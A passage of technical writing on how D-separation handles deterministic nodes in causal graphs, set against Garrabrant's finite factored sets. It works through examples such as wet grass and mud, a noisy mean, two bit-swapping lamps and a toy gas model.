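1. Find all the nodes that Z fixes. Z fixes a node if the node is in Z, or if the node is deterministic and Z fixes all its parents.
2. Add these nodes to Z and apply ordinary d-separation.

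In the example, rain and the sprinkler determine whether the grass is wet. Once we add wet grass to Z, it no longer gives any information about mud, and the rule separates the two. D-separation as stated here also covers the example of several numbers, their mean and a noisy copy of the mean, although Garrabrant and colleagues say it does not. The numbers determine the mean, so they separate it from the noisy copy, just as rain and the sprinkler separate wet grass from mud. Garrabrant and colleagues would be right only if a determined node could block a path that passes through it but not a path that starts at it.

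Mayer makes a different objection, that D-separation "leaves the functions that determine these nodes in general position". D-separation uses the fact that a node is a function of its parents, but not which function it is, so it can't find an independence that holds for one function and fails for others.

In the example of two lamps that swap two bits, both lamps are deterministic nodes with the switch and the two bits as parents. The lamps are orthogonal given the switch, but D-separation does not separate them, because the switch does not fix either bit and a path from one lamp through a bit to the other stays open. The same graph, with the same marks on its nodes, could also describe two lamps that always show the same bit as each other, and those lamps would be dependent.

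In the small model of a gas, the temperature is s₁ ⊕ s₂, so the first energy and the temperature determine the second energy. D-separation does not use this, because it allows a child to be determined by its parents but not a parent by its child and the other parents. For many functions, inferring a parent this way would be a mistake. If the grass is wet whenever it rains or the sprinkler is on, then on a rainy day it is wet whether or not the sprinkler was on. A factored set with s₁ and s₂ as factors includes the function as a partition, so the history of s₂ given the first energy and the temperature is empty.
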